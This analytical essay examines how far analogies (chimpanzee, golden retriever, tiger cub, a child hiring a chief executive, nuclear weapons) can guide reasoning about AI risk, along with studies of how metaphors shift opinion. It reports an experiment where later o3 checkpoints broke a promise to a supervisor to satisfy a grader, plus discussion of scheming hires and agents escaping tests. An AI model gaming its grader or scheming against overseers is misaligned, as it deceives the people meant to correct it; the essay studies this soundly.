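Matthew Barnett asked why Cotra compared AI to a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever. Golden retrievers also grow up among people, whose minds differ from theirs, and hardly ever attack them. Barnett accepts that the chimpanzee comparison shows that misalignment is possible, but sees no reason to think it a better guide than the retriever to what AI will probably be like.

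Chimpanzees and dogs differ mainly in their ancestry. Chimpanzees did not evolve to live with people, and raising one among people can't make up for that. People bred dogs over many generations, partly for friendliness. To apply either comparison to an AI system, we need to know what in the system corresponds to ancestry and what corresponds to upbringing.

Developers usually train a language model on a huge body of text before they train it to be helpful. If that text is like an animal's ancestry, it differs from the ancestry of either animal because people wrote it and it contains plenty of both kindness and cruelty. The helpfulness training would then be like the upbringing, and the chimpanzee's case suggests that its effects may not go very deep. But this training changes the same weights as the earlier stage, whereas raising a chimpanzee doesn't change its genes. Nothing about the process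 is similar enough to a wild animal's instincts to make the chimpanzee the better comparison.

The essay on selective breeding argues for the comparison with dogs in more detail. Breeders, like AI developers, decide which behaviour to favour and in which surroundings. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and seeing a human face triggers a strong release of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Gradient descent is also more precise than breeding, since breeders have to wait for useful variation to appear.

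The essay acknowledges that a superintelligent dog might replace us with better owners who played with it all day, and that people can live safely with dogs partly because dogs can't rearrange the world to suit themselves. Defenders of the evolution argument add that a retriever never gets the range of new options that technology gave humans, so its good behaviour doesn't show what a far more capable system would do. This difference matters, and it applies equally to the chimpanzee, which is dangerous because of its strength and not because it has thought of anything new.

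Breeding also produces friendliness only if someone selects for it. *The selfish machine* describes AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that AI systems already meet the three conditions for natural selection: they vary, later versions inherit traits from earlier ones, and the market drops the unsuccessful ones. If he is right, their character will depend partly on what customers reward. Customers might reward reliability, but the essay on breeding gives a more worrying example, a model that keeps users happy by agreeing with their delusions.

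### Tiger cubs and mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, made a similar comparison in 2025. He likened humanity to someone who owns a cute tiger cub and should worry unless he can be sure it won't want to kill him when it grows up.

The comparison depends on a tiger cub both getting stronger and becoming a predator as it grows. The growth in strength has a good counterpart in AI, since developers keep making more capable systems. The change into a predator is harder to justify as a comparison, because a cub inherits a programme of development from ancestors that lived by killing, and AI systems have no such programme. The comparison still supports the weaker warning that good behaviour in a weak system doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a strong one.

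Later that year Hinton offered a more hopeful comparison. He said the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother, and suggested that developers try to give AI systems something like maternal instincts.

A baby can't outwit or overpower its mother. It gets what it needs because she cares about it and finds its crying hard to ignore. This is a sound example of a weaker party doing well under a stronger one, but it doesn't show how to bring that about. A mother's care evolved over a long time and depends on hormones and on her relationship to the child. A lioness looks after her own cubs, but *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* notes that lions routinely kill the cubs of others. Developers would have to train such care into an AI, and Hinton said he didn't know how.

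"Controlled" is also too strong a word. A mother who cares about her baby constantly overrules it about when to sleep and what to put in its mouth. People might be well looked after under this arrangement, but they would not have the final say over AI systems.

### The child who hires a chief executive

Cotra's other household comparison, from her 2021 essay *Why AI Alignment Could Be Hard with Modern Deep Learning*, is about an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no trustworthy adult to turn to. The child must hire an adult to run it, using whatever interviews and trial tasks an eight-year-old can devise. Some applicants are "saints", who really want to help. Others are "sycophants", who do whatever will please the child, even if it harms the company later, or "schemers", who behave well only until they have control.

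Because the child understands much less than the applicants, all three kinds can give answers that satisfy the child, who then can't use those answers to choose between them. Evidence from AI training supports this part of the comparison better than it supports the comparisons with the chimpanzee or the tiger. People already score work that they can't fully check, and their feedback can make a system more convincing without making it more accurate, as in the experiment mentioned earlier.

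Hiring differs from training in ways that affect the conclusion, though. Applicants already have their motives when they apply, while an AI system's motives form during training. Developers can also adjust a system many times, test it in situations it believes are real, and use other systems to check its work, whereas the child makes only one choice. Nor can Cotra's story show how common schemers are. We know that dishonest people apply for jobs, so readers easily imagine some among the applicants, but nobody has a similar basis for estimating how often training produces a schemer.

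### What training did to o3

Researchers have tested the sycophant more directly than the other types. Højmark and colleagues, who work at the testing organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI, studied the effect of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an automated grader rewards its answers. A model may learn to do what its developers want or whatever the grader rewards. These two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

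To separate them, the researchers changed what the model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the model on different invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They used documents because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in its instructions as a test. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

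They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run, which was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

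The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any of the documents, so the belief that the grader would reward honesty made the larger difference. Whether the late version kept the promise depended heavily on what it believed would be rewarded.

The pattern also appeared across 14 coding tests. Later versions increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences, in matters such as quotation marks, over those of users or developers, although the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. The versions differed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader. In a separate test of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, the average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points for the ordinary model and 86 for a version trained in how to cheat on tests.

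These results support the claim that training can produce an aim other than the intended one, and they do so within a single training run, as Pope's objection requires. But they differ from the sucralose example, in which humans came to want things that once went along with reproduction and mostly ignore reproduction itself. The late version of o3 did something closer to the reverse by attending to the score. A human counterpart would be someone who learns that natural selection favors leaving more descendants and so has as many children as possible.

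Pope wrote in 2023 that training a network on an objective almost never gives it the goal of maximising that objective. The o3 results are evidence against "almost never", though a model can take account of its grader without caring about reward above everything else. His advice not to reward bad actions is also harder to follow than it sounds, because a model that seeks reward and correctly guesses what the grader wants will give good answers throughout training, so there may be no bad actions to avoid rewarding.

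The missing safety training limits what we can conclude from the study about the products people use. The researchers also chose tasks that put the grader in conflict with somebody else, and such conflicts may be rarer in ordinary work. But the comparison between earlier and later versions doesn't depend on how common these conflicts are. It gives Hinton's warning about growth some support that a comparison with tigers can't, because it shows that a model's dispositions can change as training continues, in a direction its developers didn't choose.

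The experiment can't distinguish Cotra's sycophants from her schemers. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a way to protect some other goal, because both kinds behave alike while a grader is present. The two kinds might behave very differently if no grader could affect them.

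## Do analogies change what people believe and what governments do?

Comparing AI to a tiger cub or a golden retriever can change someone's mind even if the comparison is a poor argument. Most experiments on how analogies change minds are about war and crime, and the effects they found are smaller and less certain than people often assume.

### Reminders of past wars

In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked students how the United States should respond to an invented crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small democracy. Some students read a version with passing reminders of the Second World War, in which refugees fled in boxcars and officials held their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. Others read a version with reminders of the Vietnam War, in which refugees fled in small boats and the briefing took place in Dean Rusk Hall, named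 after the secretary of state during that war. Students who read the first version recommended a more forceful response, although these details were irrelevant to the decision.

The experiment shows that an irrelevant resemblance can influence advice, but not how often this happens in governments. The students had nothing at stake, while an official deciding about a real war has weeks of briefings and colleagues who bring up other precedents.

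### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city. The rest of the report, including the crime figures, was the same. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of the "beast" group suggested mainly enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56% of the "virus" group. The rest favoured reforms such as better schools. Only 3% named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report, and nearly everyone else pointed to the statistics.

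In a second experiment a single word, "beast" or "virus", made almost as much difference. The word had no effect when people supplied a synonym for it before reading a report without the metaphor, so it seems the word has to describe crime to make a difference. When the metaphor came in the first sentence, 40% of the "beast" group and 22% of the "virus" group chose to look up more about police or prisons, but when it came in the last sentence, the difference disappeared. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that a metaphor affects how people interpret what they read next. If they are right, an article that opens with Cortés will influence readers more than one that ends with him.

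Other researchers have had trouble repeating these results. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four experiments and added a neutral version that called crime a "problem". In two of the experiments, they also asked people's opinions before the reading. People moved towards enforcement after reading about crime, whichever version they read. The first three experiments could have missed a small effect, so the researchers ran a fourth with 1,026 people and again found none.

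Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*. Their argument depended on how to classify one of the five policies that participants could choose, setting up neighbourhood watch programmes. In 2011 people had rated this policy as leaning towards enforcement, at 59 on a scale from 0 to 100. By 2014 the rating had fallen to 37, which made the policy a reform. When they reclassified it and combined part of Steen and colleagues' data with new data of their own, 34.0% of the "beast" group chose enforcement, compared with 29.6% of the "virus" group. Under the old classification, the effect had run in the opposite direction. The reclassification is reasonable, but the effect is not very solid, because it reverses when one answer changes category.

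They therefore ran another experiment with only two options, street patrols and education. The table compares it with the earlier ones.

| Experiment | People | Chose enforcement after "beast" | Chose enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, several phrases | 485 | 74% | 56% |
| 2011, one word | 253 | 71% | 54% |
| 2014, the largest of the four | 1,026, a third of them in the neutral group | 53% | 55% |
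| 2015, two options | 521 | 61% | 53% |

Thibodeau and Boroditsky count the last result as statistically significant because people's choices matched their metaphor more than half the time. A direct comparison of the two groups is less convincing because the difference is 7.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8.5 points either way, so it could be zero.

Christmann and Göhring (2016) tested 115 people and reported a successful replication in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*. However, they left out answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally and used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. When they included the mixed answers, as the original researchers had, the effect was no longer significant.

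A single metaphor probably shifts opinion on crime by a few percentage points at most. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky wrote that the metaphor made more difference than whether someone was a Democrat or a Republican. But in their 2015 experiment with two options, Democrats and Republicans differed by 22 points, about three times the difference between the two metaphor groups.

### Experiments with descriptions of AI

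Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, note that few controlled experiments measure how language affects people's views of AI. Their experiment varied how human-like the wording was. It did not test specific comparisons, such as whether likening AI to a chimpanzee alarms people more than likening it to a retriever. The experiment is still useful, because much of the worry about metaphors for AI is that they make machines sound like people.

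They recruited Americans online between January and May 2026 and analysed the answers of 815 who passed a reading test. Most read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest what to watch or buy. One version of the text stated that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other stated that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions such as who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, and whether humans might lose control of it.

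The evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the last. The experiment can't rule out a very small effect, or one that builds up over years. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that descriptions of AI influence how people understand the systems and which roles people allow them to fill. That may be true in the long run, but the wording used in a single sitting doesn't seem to have much effect.

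Another 97 participants read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they were clearly more negative about AI's effect on society. They also had less confidence in safety testing, but this result is weaker because the questions about testing differed before and after the reading. The result on loss of control, the topic closest to the debate about superintelligence, was inconclusive.

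One of these articles suggested that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. The experiment can't show whether this comparison had any effect, because the articles also contained many direct claims about danger. Hou and colleagues think that readers respond more to what a text claims than to its style. An analogy can combine the two, since "AI is like a nuclear weapon" is a vivid phrase and also a claim about how much damage AI could do.

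Researchers could test this directly by giving people the same facts about AI, comparing it to a chimpanzee, to a retriever or to no animal, and then asking how likely they think a loss of control is. They would need nearly 1,600 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points on a question that about half of each group answered yes to. They would also have to contact people again later, because the effects of the conversations with AI systems described earlier mostly faded within months.

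### What Americans compare AI to

Outside experiments, people choose their own comparisons. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues surveyed about a thousand Americans in each of twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024, asking for the best metaphor for how AI works. The samples matched the population in age, gender, ethnicity and education, and produced 11,790 usable answers. Software sorted most of the answers into 50 groups by meaning, which the researchers merged by hand into 20.

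The most common comparisons were with a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%), a robot (8%) and a computer (7%). Only 57 people, or 0.5%, called AI a thief. Comparisons common in the debate about AI risk were rare or had a different meaning. About 4% mentioned a genie or something similar, but they were mostly thinking of its powers, not of wishes that go wrong. Animals made up 2%, and one person who chose a dog was thinking of teaching it tricks. This isn't very surprising, because the question was about how AI works, not whether it is dangerous.

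Teachers, friends and assistants became more common answers over time, and computers and search engines became less common. To measure how human-like each metaphor was, the researchers had a language model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the period. A score for warmth, which measured how close the wording was to words such as "friendly", rose by 41%, and a similar score for competence fell by 8%.

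People who called AI a thief trusted it less and were less willing to use it, while those who called it a brain or a god trusted it more. Together, age, gender, ethnicity, the date and how often people used AI tools explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the metaphors and the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence raised this to 21%.

This correlation could have several causes. Calling AI a friend might make someone trust it more, but someone who already trusts AI is also more likely to call it a friend. A good experience with a chatbot might lead to both. Someone who says that AI is "like a wise old friend" has more or less said that they trust it, so the metaphor may be another measure of the same attitude.

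Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show causation. They still advise companies to be careful with figurative language because it may affect how people behave, and suggest that "tool" may be more accurate than "genie" or "god". The advice may be sensible, but it relies on an effect that the survey didn't measure. Measuring it would require assigning the metaphors at random, as in the crime experiments.

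### How comparisons enter law and policy

A comparison might matter more in government than in an opinion poll, because a court or a ministry can turn it into a rule. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a review by Matthijs Maas, collects 55 ways of describing AI and sorts them into five themes: what AI is (a brain or an alien, for example), how it works (autocomplete), our relation to it (a tool, an animal or a slave), what people use it for (a weapon, a judge or the new electricity), and its side effects (a pollutant or a source of catastrophic risk).

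Several of these are descriptions rather than analogies, but descriptions can also influence policy. AI is software, for example, and companies sell it as a product. If lawmakers think of it mainly as a product, they will probably turn to product-safety law, which Maas warns can miss dangers that arise while a system is still in development.

He distinguishes five stages at which a metaphor can make a difference.

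1. Invention: in the early 2000s, calling electric cars "computers on wheels" may have helped to keep engineers and investors interested after General Motors cancelled its own model.
2. Research: the likeness between computer code and legal texts encouraged legal scholars to study what code does to society.
3. The political agenda: vivid accounts of injuries helped the campaigns to ban blinding lasers and landmines, but a similar approach has been less successful against "killer robots".
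4. The choice of policy: early debates about nanotechnology drew on asbestos and genetically modified crops, two technologies that people already associated with danger.
5. Legislation and the courts: judges often decide how an old law applies to a new technology by asking which familiar thing it most resembles.

A copyright dispute shows how much can depend on the last stage. People who sued the makers of the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney called these systems "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of the pictures used in training. Critics replied that the systems don't store copies, and compared them instead to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting. That comparison would suggest that training is fair use or falls outside copyright law.

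Each side's comparison contains a factual claim about what is inside the model. The collage argument depends on whether the model contains the copies, which experts can check by examining it. A judge who had already settled on "collage" or "inspector" might never ask them to check. Maas suggests that a metaphor can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose, which may be true of a label but not of a comparison that makes a factual claim.

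Examples like these show that comparisons accompany decisions. Showing that comparisons cause decisions is much harder, because lawyers and politicians pick comparisons that suit what they already want. The plaintiffs, for example, didn't sue because of the collage comparison.

### Nuclear weapons as a model for AI

The comparison with nuclear technology is one of the most influential in AI policy. In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI proposed an international body for superintelligence modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

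People who make this comparison point out that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and promise a large advantage to the country that leads. The size of the possible harm is often the main reason for the comparison, since few other technologies offer a precedent for one that might cause a global catastrophe.

AI also differs from nuclear weapons in that it has thousands of uses rather than one. Private companies lead in AI, whereas states controlled nuclear research almost from the start. Experts still disagree about how dangerous AI is, but everyone had seen what a nuclear weapon did to Hiroshima. The table lists some lessons researchers have proposed and a weak point in each.

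| Nuclear precedent | Proposed lesson for AI | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb | Don't postpone safety work in the hope that secrecy will preserve a lead | It is one case, and nobody can rerun it |
| Neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed | Rivals could deter a dash for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage it | A missile launch is easier to detect than progress inside a data centre |
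| IAEA inspectors keep track of nuclear material | An international agency could inspect AI projects | Software is easy to copy and hide |
| Governments restrict access to enriched uranium and plutonium | Governments could restrict access to advanced chips | Chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to find |
| Nuclear operators must show in advance that risks are below a set limit | AI developers should have to do the same | It is hard to see inside AI systems, and their safety goals can be vague |

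Writers on AI often draw warnings from the Baruch Plan. In 1946 the United States proposed that countries hand over their dangerous nuclear activities to an international authority. The Soviet Union refused. According to one work in Hatz's review, it saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. The lesson for AI is that rivals will see a treaty as unfair if it locks in one country's lead. The same work contrasts the plan with the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading.

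But historians give other reasons for the plan's failure, including the growing hostility of the Cold War, both countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. If the hostility alone was enough to prevent any agreement, a fairer plan would have failed too. Diplomats working on AI would then do better to build trust through smaller agreements than to redesign the treaty. A warning from history therefore needs a key relation just as much as a prediction does, because people have to know why something failed before they can avoid repeating it.

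### What a failed comparison can teach

Many authors in the review think that a copy of the IAEA would not work for AI. Hatz argues that this finding is useful, because working out why a policy doesn't transfer can point to one that might. The IAEA can do its job largely because nuclear material is physical, is hard to make, and gives off radiation that instruments can detect. Computer programs have none of these properties, but the most advanced chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make, so several researchers have moved from proposing inspections of AI systems to proposing controls on chips.

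The new comparison, between chips and uranium, also fails eventually. Training an advanced model takes a great many chips, but once someone releases the trained weights, other people can copy the model and run it with far fewer. Uranium has no real equivalent. This difference suggests that chip controls would have to be combined with measures to stop anyone from stealing or leaking the weights.

Hatz sees two other uses for the comparison that don't require a close match. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, which help people describe a rivalry precisely, including how it differs from the Cold War. It also makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss. Governments seriously considered international control of the atomic bomb in the 1940s, so a similar proposal for AI isn't obviously absurd. This precedent is weak support for the proposal, however, because those governments never agreed on international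 control.

The review can't show whether nuclear history is a better guide than aviation or medicine. Hatz included only works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so authors who considered the comparison and abandoned it would not appear.

### From proposals to government action

So far, the nuclear comparison is easier to find in proposals than in law. Hatz notes that the European Union's AI Act, for example, draws on product-safety regulation.

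The most common Cold War comparison in American politics is the race. Most of the researchers in Hatz's review think it is wrong to call competition in AI as a whole an arms race, because AI is a technology with many uses, not a weapon. But according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), American policymakers routinely use the idea of a race with China to argue for light regulation. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on "Winning the AI Race" in 2025, he said the way to win was to innovate faster, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

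The same history could support the opposite policy, since the United States and the Soviet Union also signed treaties to limit their weapons. In one model in Hatz's review, safety research could make a race more dangerous by encouraging competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. Cruz's choice of the race over the treaties may be better evidence of his view of regulation than of where that view came from. Stronger evidence that the comparison had an effect would be a politician who changed position after hearing it, or private records of officials relying on it when they had no audience to persuade.

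## How much weight should an analogy carry in an argument about AI risk?

Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that people debating AI risk should largely stop relying on analogies. He asked why AI should be like a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever.

### Barnett's case

Barnett collected ten analogies from the debate. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that building AI was a bit like inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves forever. The podcaster Rob Wiblin compared predicting AI's behaviour to working out how an octopus will think when only its sea-snail ancestors exist. Others mentioned an engineered virus, the sorcerer's apprentice, and coders casting spells without knowing what would come through the portal.

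Barnett accepts analogies that explain an idea or convey how someone pictures it. He objects that listeners mistake them for arguments, often because speakers want them taken that way. Speakers also tend to choose a comparison for the image it evokes, and the image brings in details nobody has defended. Someone who hears AI compared to an alien may imagine a creature that wants to exterminate us, even if the speaker meant only that AI is hard to predict.

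Barnett also sees a double standard. He says people who worry about AI are quick to explain what is wrong with comparing it to a toaster or Google Maps. Cotra, for example, pointed out that programmers decided how Google Maps should work and wrote the code accordingly, whereas nobody produces AI systems that way. Barnett agrees with her, and asks people to examine the alarming comparisons just as closely.

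### What his critics said

Barnett also predicted a future in which AIs are "born directly into our society", work alongside people and befriend hundreds of millions of them. One critic replied that this wording makes AI sound like a child, and that the same prediction would sound sinister if readers had just been told to think of AIs as incomprehensible aliens. The critic thought an unstated analogy was worse than an open one because readers can't easily challenge it.

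Barnett correctly replied that he had labelled the passage as an evocative picture and not an argument. The exchange still shows how hard it is to describe a future AI system without comparing it to something familiar.

Another critic objected to Barnett's claim that his picture was a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. Barnett had given no explicit model or concrete predictions, the critic argued, so his extrapolation rested on intuition just as an analogy does. This is a fair criticism of what Barnett wrote, but an extrapolation can be turned into a forecast with a number and a date, which is much harder to do with a comparison to chimpanzees.

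A more constructive suggestion was that speakers pair each analogy with a plausible rival and explain where between the two they think AI falls. This works only if the rival is one the other side would choose. In the interview Barnett criticised, Wiblin did mention the view of AI as a tool, but Barnett thought this was a weak rival because few well-informed optimists think of AI as something like Google Maps.

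One participant defended treating the two sides differently. If people wrongly expect a catastrophe, they lose time and some benefits, but if they wrongly expect safety, everyone may die. That is a reason to take precautions even if a catastrophe is fairly unlikely, just as people insure a house without believing that it will probably burn down. It isn't a reason to accept weaker evidence that a catastrophe is likely.

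### The complaint about parables

The argument resumed when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book relies on parables where it should give evidence. The chapter on why AI would have alien aims contains about 800 words of dialogue between two extraterrestrials and more than 1,400 about an invented chatbot called Mink, but by their account effectively no research on real systems. One of the book's three parts is a story about a fictional AI called Sable.

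Barnett and colleagues particularly disliked an analogy that Yudkowsky and Soares use in their online supplement when discussing whether slow progress would make AI safer. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people who enslave young dragons will be burned when the dragons mature, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would help their owners.

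But they use analogies themselves. To show that there are many stages between a powerless system and an unstoppable one, they cite Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which can't take over the world. Microsoft is a real example, but it is made up of people, most of whom would presumably refuse to help it wipe out humanity, so its limited power may not be the only reason it is safe.

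They also imagine a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but it would be silly to think so without specific evidence. They find it equally implausible that friendly AI systems are hiding murderous plans. The reasoning is sound for colleagues, because people have eaten a great many office cookies and almost none were poisoned. Nobody has a comparable record for systems more capable than humans. Existing systems do have a record, and in 2025 Barnett and colleagues could write that users rarely, if ever, caught one plotting to kill everyone. The agents that broke out of their tests in 2026 were not plotting that either, but they showed that a system can be friendly to its users and still do things its developers never wanted.

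Collier, who herself worries about superintelligence, made a related complaint in her September 2025 review, *More Was Possible*, calling the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". For example, the book argues that AI systems will have strange values because developers grow them through training instead of designing them. But Yudkowsky had already reached this conclusion in 2006, when he expected programmers to design AI by hand. He may have had good reasons both times, but if he would have drawn the same conclusion either way, the fact that developers grow their systems gives it little support.

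Collier considers the argument in Yudkowsky's old blog posts coherent, though she disagrees with it, and advises readers to go there instead of to the book. This suggests that the book can be partly defended on the grounds that its parables introduce arguments made at length elsewhere. Lawfare's review noted that the book comes with extensive online resources to address objections, but judged the central thesis unproven.

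Readers who answered Barnett and colleagues defended the method itself. They argued that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, so it makes no sense to demand examples now. In their view, if a person can work out how a system might deceive the people training it, that is already a reason for concern. They are right that an argument can show that something could happen without an experiment. But the book's parables can't support a claim as strong as the one in its title, that everyone will die.

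*This is a review of the reviews* offers a different defence. It says that worried reviewers who disliked the evolution analogy should make it much clearer that they share the book's alarm. This may be good advice for a campaign, but it doesn't make the analogy better evidence.

Critics of the book's parables also used analogies. One reviewer, who put the chance of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone at 2.6%, was annoyed that the book often offered metaphors instead of arguments. He then compared training an AI to feeding a rat when it does one thing and shocking it when it does another.

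### What the two sides disagree about

A little arithmetic makes the dispute clearer. Every analogy of this kind depends on a mechanism in the source, which may or may not also operate in AI. Let m be the probability that it does. Let p₁ be the probability of the outcome if the mechanism operates in AI, and p₀ the probability of the outcome if it doesn't. Then:

P(outcome) = m × p₁ + (1 − m) × p₀

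Suppose the mechanism would lead to a loss of control nine times out of ten, so p₁ = 0.9. Without it, suppose AI would still escape control one time in ten for other reasons, so p₀ = 0.1. If there is a 30% chance that AI works like the source of the analogy, the probability of losing control is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34.

| Change | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| None | 0.34 |
| The mechanism always produces the outcome (p₁ = 1) | 0.37 |
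| AI is twice as likely to work like the source (m = 0.6) | 0.58 |
| AI definitely doesn't work like the source (m = 0) | 0.10 |

People who defend an analogy often add detail about the source. More research on Cortés might raise our estimate of how reliably a small force with local allies wins, but in this example even complete certainty would add only three percentage points, while doubling m would add 24. The argument therefore depends mainly on m, and we can learn much about m only from facts about AI. The experiments on o3, for instance, are better evidence of what training does to a model's aims than any fact about sweeteners.

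Refuting an analogy doesn't reduce the probability to zero either. It leaves p₀, which depends on all the other ways things could go wrong. Someone who shows that AI is nothing like a chimpanzee has removed one reason for worry, but still has to estimate how likely trouble is without it. A rival comparison can help with that estimate. If the only alternative to a chimpanzee were a golden retriever, p₀ would be the chance that the retriever attacks.

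The formula is exact, but its inputs may not be. p₁ is a probability for AI, so copying its value from the source assumes that nothing else about AI interferes with the mechanism. A single value of m is also a simplification, because the mechanism may operate only partly or only in some systems.

### Black holes in a water tank

Philosophers of physics have studied how much weight an analogy can carry where nobody can examine the target. Stephen Hawking predicted in the 1970s that black holes give off heat, but too little for astronomers to detect against the background radiation of space. In 1981 the physicist William Unruh pointed out that a fluid flowing faster than sound traps sound much as a black hole traps light, and that the same equations describe both. Physicists have since built such "dumb holes" with water waves and very cold gases, and some report detecting the equivalent of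 Hawking's radiation.

In *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016) worked out when a result like this is evidence about real black holes. Let E be the laboratory result and M the claim that Hawking's model describes black holes correctly. If the matching equations are the only link between the two systems, E does not change the probability of M, so P(M|E) = P(M).

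The result is evidence only if some uncertain assumption, X, makes both models more likely to be right. Here X is the assumption that the poorly understood physics at extremely high frequencies makes no significant difference to the radiation. A successful experiment makes X more probable, which makes M more probable.

Before any experiment, Dardashti and colleagues' formula for the probability of M is the same as the one above, with m as the probability of X. They also found that however many kinds of dumb hole physicists build, the probability of M can rise by at most (1 − m) × (p₁ − p₀). With the numbers used earlier, the maximum rise is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, from 0.34 to 0.90. At that limit, physicists would be sure of X, but the model could still be wrong about black holes for some other reason.

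*Prospects for Analogue Confirmation*, a 2022 paper by Bartha, questions how much this proves. In Bartha's example, someone tosses a coin. If it lands heads, they put a coin biased towards heads in each of two boxes, and if it lands tails, they put a coin biased towards tails in each. They take one box away, open the other and toss the coin inside. It lands heads, which is evidence that the coin in the missing box is also biased towards heads.

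If the first toss was fair and the biased coins land their favoured way 80% of the time, the probability rises from 50% to 80%, but only because the same toss decided what went into both boxes. With a separate toss for each box, it would have stayed at 50%. Bartha argues that the formal model assumes a link of this kind, and that someone still has to justify it for black holes.

Nappo and Cangiotti (2022), in *What is so special about analogue simulations?*, take a middle position. They note that Galileo couldn't prove independently that light behaves the same way near the Moon as on Earth, so his argument for lunar mountains assumed part of what was in dispute. They think the wavy edge of the shadow was still evidence, because it was more likely if the Moon was the same kind of body as Earth than if it wasn't. But they object that Dardashti and colleagues give X a starting probability above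 50%. The theorem behind that figure holds only under three conditions, and nobody has shown that black holes meet them.

If Nappo and Cangiotti are right, people may argue from an unproved link between AI and something else, as long as they assign a low m to reflect their doubts about the link. Experiments on today's models are then the nearest equivalent of the water tank. They produce new observations, which are relevant to superintelligence to the extent that the same things shape the behaviour of today's models and of a superintelligence.

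Most of the stories in this debate add no new observations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people usually already know the information in an analogy, so by the ordinary rules of probability it can't count as new evidence. Someone who knows how Pizarro took Cuzco has no reason to change their estimate of AI risk when they hear the story again, though it might make them notice a possibility they had overlooked.

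### What selection does to the evidence

The encyclopedia also calls presenting an analogy "always partisan", and we can calculate how much this matters. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that advanced AI is seriously dangerous. Suppose also that each source someone might compare it with has a 60% chance of pointing to danger if the danger is real, and a 40% chance if it isn't.

Suppose you start with a 20% probability that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. You then draw one source at random, and it points to danger. That result is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, so the new odds are 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375. As a probability, this is 0.375/1.375, or about 27%.

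Now suppose that an advocate looks at five sources and shows you one that points to danger. The advocate can do this unless all five are reassuring. The chance of finding at least one alarming source is:

- if the danger is real, 1 − 0.4⁵ = 0.990
- if it is not, 1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.922

The advocate would very probably have found something either way, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.073. That raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.268 and the probability from 20% to about 21%. If you treated the advocate's choice as a random draw, you would raise your estimate by about seven percentage points instead of one.

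The same reasoning applies to reassuring analogies. One drawn at random would lower the 20% to about 14%, but one that an advocate picked from five would lower it only to about 19%.

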